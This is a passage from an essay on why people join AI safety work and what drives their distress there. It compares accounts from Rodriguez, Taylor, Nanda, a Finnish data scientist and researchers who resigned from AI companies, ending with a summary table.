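Luisa Rodriguez was initially excited about existential risk partly because she could work on something important that few people took seriously. She now finds even the best outcomes scary, because AI might change the world beyond recognition within a few years. When she told 80,000 Hours listeners why she found it hard to rest, she first thought of the good her work might do. On reflection, she recognized that she also wanted people to admire her, and wanted her manager to see her as a hard worker because she likes being "a good student".

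Guilt is another explanation for Rodriguez's strain. In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), she says she thinks she would be better off feeling less guilty. She also says that people who keep asking whether they could do more good end up feeling inadequate, because they almost always could.

The same programme includes a former chief executive of 80,000 Hours who, in earlier jobs, used to lose an hour of work before weekly meetings with his boss. He was so worried about how little he had done that week that he felt as though a lion were chasing him. Someone in AI safety who felt the same way could easily think AI was the cause.

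Rodriguez's account therefore only partly supports the critics. She is afraid and finds it hard to rest, but she didn't start out that way, and much of the pressure she describes would remain if she stopped believing that AI was dangerous.

The forum post that estimated what poor mental health costs the field describes a similar change. Its writer came to AI safety hoping to have a large impact, but found the work increasingly stressful because other people seemed determined to build what the writer was trying to prevent. The writer got little help from existing directories when looking for a therapist, and is still in the field and still anxious.

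People who struggle with fear while working in AI safety mainly blame the danger of AI. But several of the remedies they suggest, such as better managers and less admiration for overwork, would help in any demanding job. A commenter thought their explanation was partly true but also flattering, because people would rather believe they are suffering from the importance of their work than from long hours and competition for status. Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where people who did the same job at different companies solved technical problems together, which also made him feel less alone with those problems. If similar meetings would help in AI safety, isolation may be part of what makes the fear so hard to live with.

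In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor explains that she turned down Google in 2015 to work at MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley where Yudkowsky was a leading figure. MIRI paid less, but she thought alignment was more important and liked talking to the people who worked on it. She found the mathematics very fun, at least for a time, and did some of her best research there.

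In October 2017, Taylor had a severe mental health crisis and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She was then severely depressed for months and hadn't fully recovered when she wrote about it. She mainly blames secrecy and social pressure. Around 2017, leaders at the institute came to expect human-level AI sooner, and many researchers began working on secret projects that they weren't supposed to ask each other about. People discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post about when AI might arrive, saying it could make AI arrive sooner. She had heard for more than a year that ordinary actions like this might help destroy the world, so she isn't surprised that she came to fear the power of her own thoughts.

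A commenter on Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* offered a rival explanation that emphasised a social circle outside MIRI and its use of psychedelic drugs. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* that before she knew the circle's central figure well, she had taken psychedelics and already thought that people around her were behaving harmfully. She also wrote that her job required her to think seriously about AI causing extreme suffering. She accepts that many influences contributed. Someone who had spent six years at MIRI and CFAR had a very different experience there, but didn't think this made her account false.

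Outsiders can't tell which cause mattered most. Taylor joined because the work was interesting and important, but that didn't protect her. If her explanation is even partly right, her leaders' sense of urgency harmed her by changing the rules of her workplace.

### Pressure to have an opinion

Neel Nanda describes nearly the opposite pressure in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*. In his final year at university, he accepted the simple argument that something smarter than people could be dangerous. He was also considering a safe job in quantitative finance that he knew he would enjoy. People in AI safety told him not to rely on other people's views. He took this to mean that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety mattered and which research would help most. The task seemed impossible, and he almost gave up on the field.

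Instead, he took a year out and did three internships. He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability because the research excited him, though he still relied on other people's judgment about a lot of it. By 26 he was leading an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and had mentored 50 junior researchers. He told 80,000 Hours that he had entered a tiny, fast-growing area at the right time, and that he finds supervising people "really fun".

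Nanda says he is generally an anxious person, but he mainly blames the way he interpreted the advice to think for himself. He now believes people can start working without a complete view of their own, since even a PhD student needs years to form one about a much narrower question. This is a problem for critics who want newcomers to defer less, because too much pressure to be independent could also drive good people away.

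Knowing he could go back to finance probably helped Nanda too, because it let him explore AI safety for a year. An equally anxious student who got no internships and had rent to pay might have taken a finance job and never written about it.

A data scientist who helps run an effective altruism group in Finland never went into AI safety. She kept finding reasons not to form an opinion about AI risk: first that she knew too little about it, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it, and then that other risks seemed more important. Eventually she read two books and took a course, where she realized she had begun to speak as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, with more confident opinions than she really had. After each meeting, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed.

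She once texted a friend that she was scared but didn't know of what. She later realised she had been afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, because she liked the group and didn't want to insult people who cared about the risk. This was a fear of losing her place among friends rather than a fear of catastrophe. She may also have found the arguments weak. She built AI systems for a living, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made her take the danger less seriously. She asked three people on the course who already had machine learning experience what had influenced them, and all three named that book.

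She also asked friends what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought AI risk was important and interesting. If that's typical, fear and curiosity may often begin together, and people who feel neither may leave the field before a survey of researchers can include them.

Social pressure can also change people who are happy to be in the field. The resident who burned out during a summer in the Bay Area also stepped back from some of the safety work they had been doing before. That account is less certain than the others because it comes from another resident, who mostly enjoyed the summer but noticed that it had changed which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague had picked up so many gestures and speech habits from the people around him that someone could tell who had influenced him.

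### Researchers who left AI companies

People who resign publicly usually explain why they left an employer, and may say little about why they joined. Mrinank Sharma wrote in his February 2026 letter to colleagues at Anthropic that he had achieved what he hoped to there and was proud of his work. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reports that his concerns included bioterrorism as well as AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", a line that Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes.

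Jacob Coxon was more specific when he resigned from Anthropic that September. After three years of research there and at OpenAI, he said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes his strongest accusation.

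These statements don't show that fear had worn either man out. People also leave jobs because they are tired or want to try something else, and a public resignation letter may not mention those reasons. VKTR's *A World in Peril* (2026) lists two other Anthropic employees who left in early 2026 to "start something new". A third, the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, moved to OpenAI to run its preparedness work. He wrote that the risks were great and that there was "not much time". He seems to have joined another AI company because he felt the work was urgent, whereas Coxon left one because of his concerns.

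### Comparing the accounts

The table leaves out the data scientist, who never joined, and people whose accounts give too little detail about their motives.

| Person | Reason for getting involved | What changed | Main explanation for distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford student | Dread | Too early to tell | Social pressure, in other people's cases |
| Reader of Yudkowsky's post | Belief that nobody had a workable plan | Too early to tell | None reported |
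| Researcher, now 24 | Dread, apparently | Became calmer and kept working | Fear |
| Former rationalist insider | Not stated | Stopped using fear as a motive | Fear covering an older pain |
| Writer on mental health | Wanting to have an impact | Became anxious and stayed | The danger from AI |
| Rodriguez | Excitement and a sense of opportunity | Became more afraid and stayed | Fear, guilt and wanting approval |
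| Taylor | Interest and importance | Became terrified and left MIRI | Secrecy and social pressure |
| Nanda | Belief in the risk, with other motives | Became excited by the research | Pressure to form his own views |

Six of these eight people were looking back on at least a year of involvement. Five of the six describe a clear change in what drove them, so most had different motives a few years later than when they joined. The exception is the writer on mental health, who became anxious but still seems to want mainly to have an impact. Rodriguez and Taylor became more frightened, while the 24-year-old and the former insider became less frightened.

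Three of the eight mainly blame fear or the danger behind it, and three mainly blame social pressure. Rodriguez gives a mixture of reasons, and the reader of Yudkowsky's post reports no distress. Only Taylor puts much of the blame on workplace rules, which are hard to separate from social pressure in her case.

None of them mainly blames short contracts or a lack of money, although insecure jobs are one of the most plausible explanations for burnout in the field. Job insecurity may matter less than it seems to. But people who leave because their funding ran out may write a short post about funding, as one did after four years of trying, or write nothing at all. People who are repeatedly turned down for grants may also find it easier to tell strangers about their fear of extinction than about the rejections.
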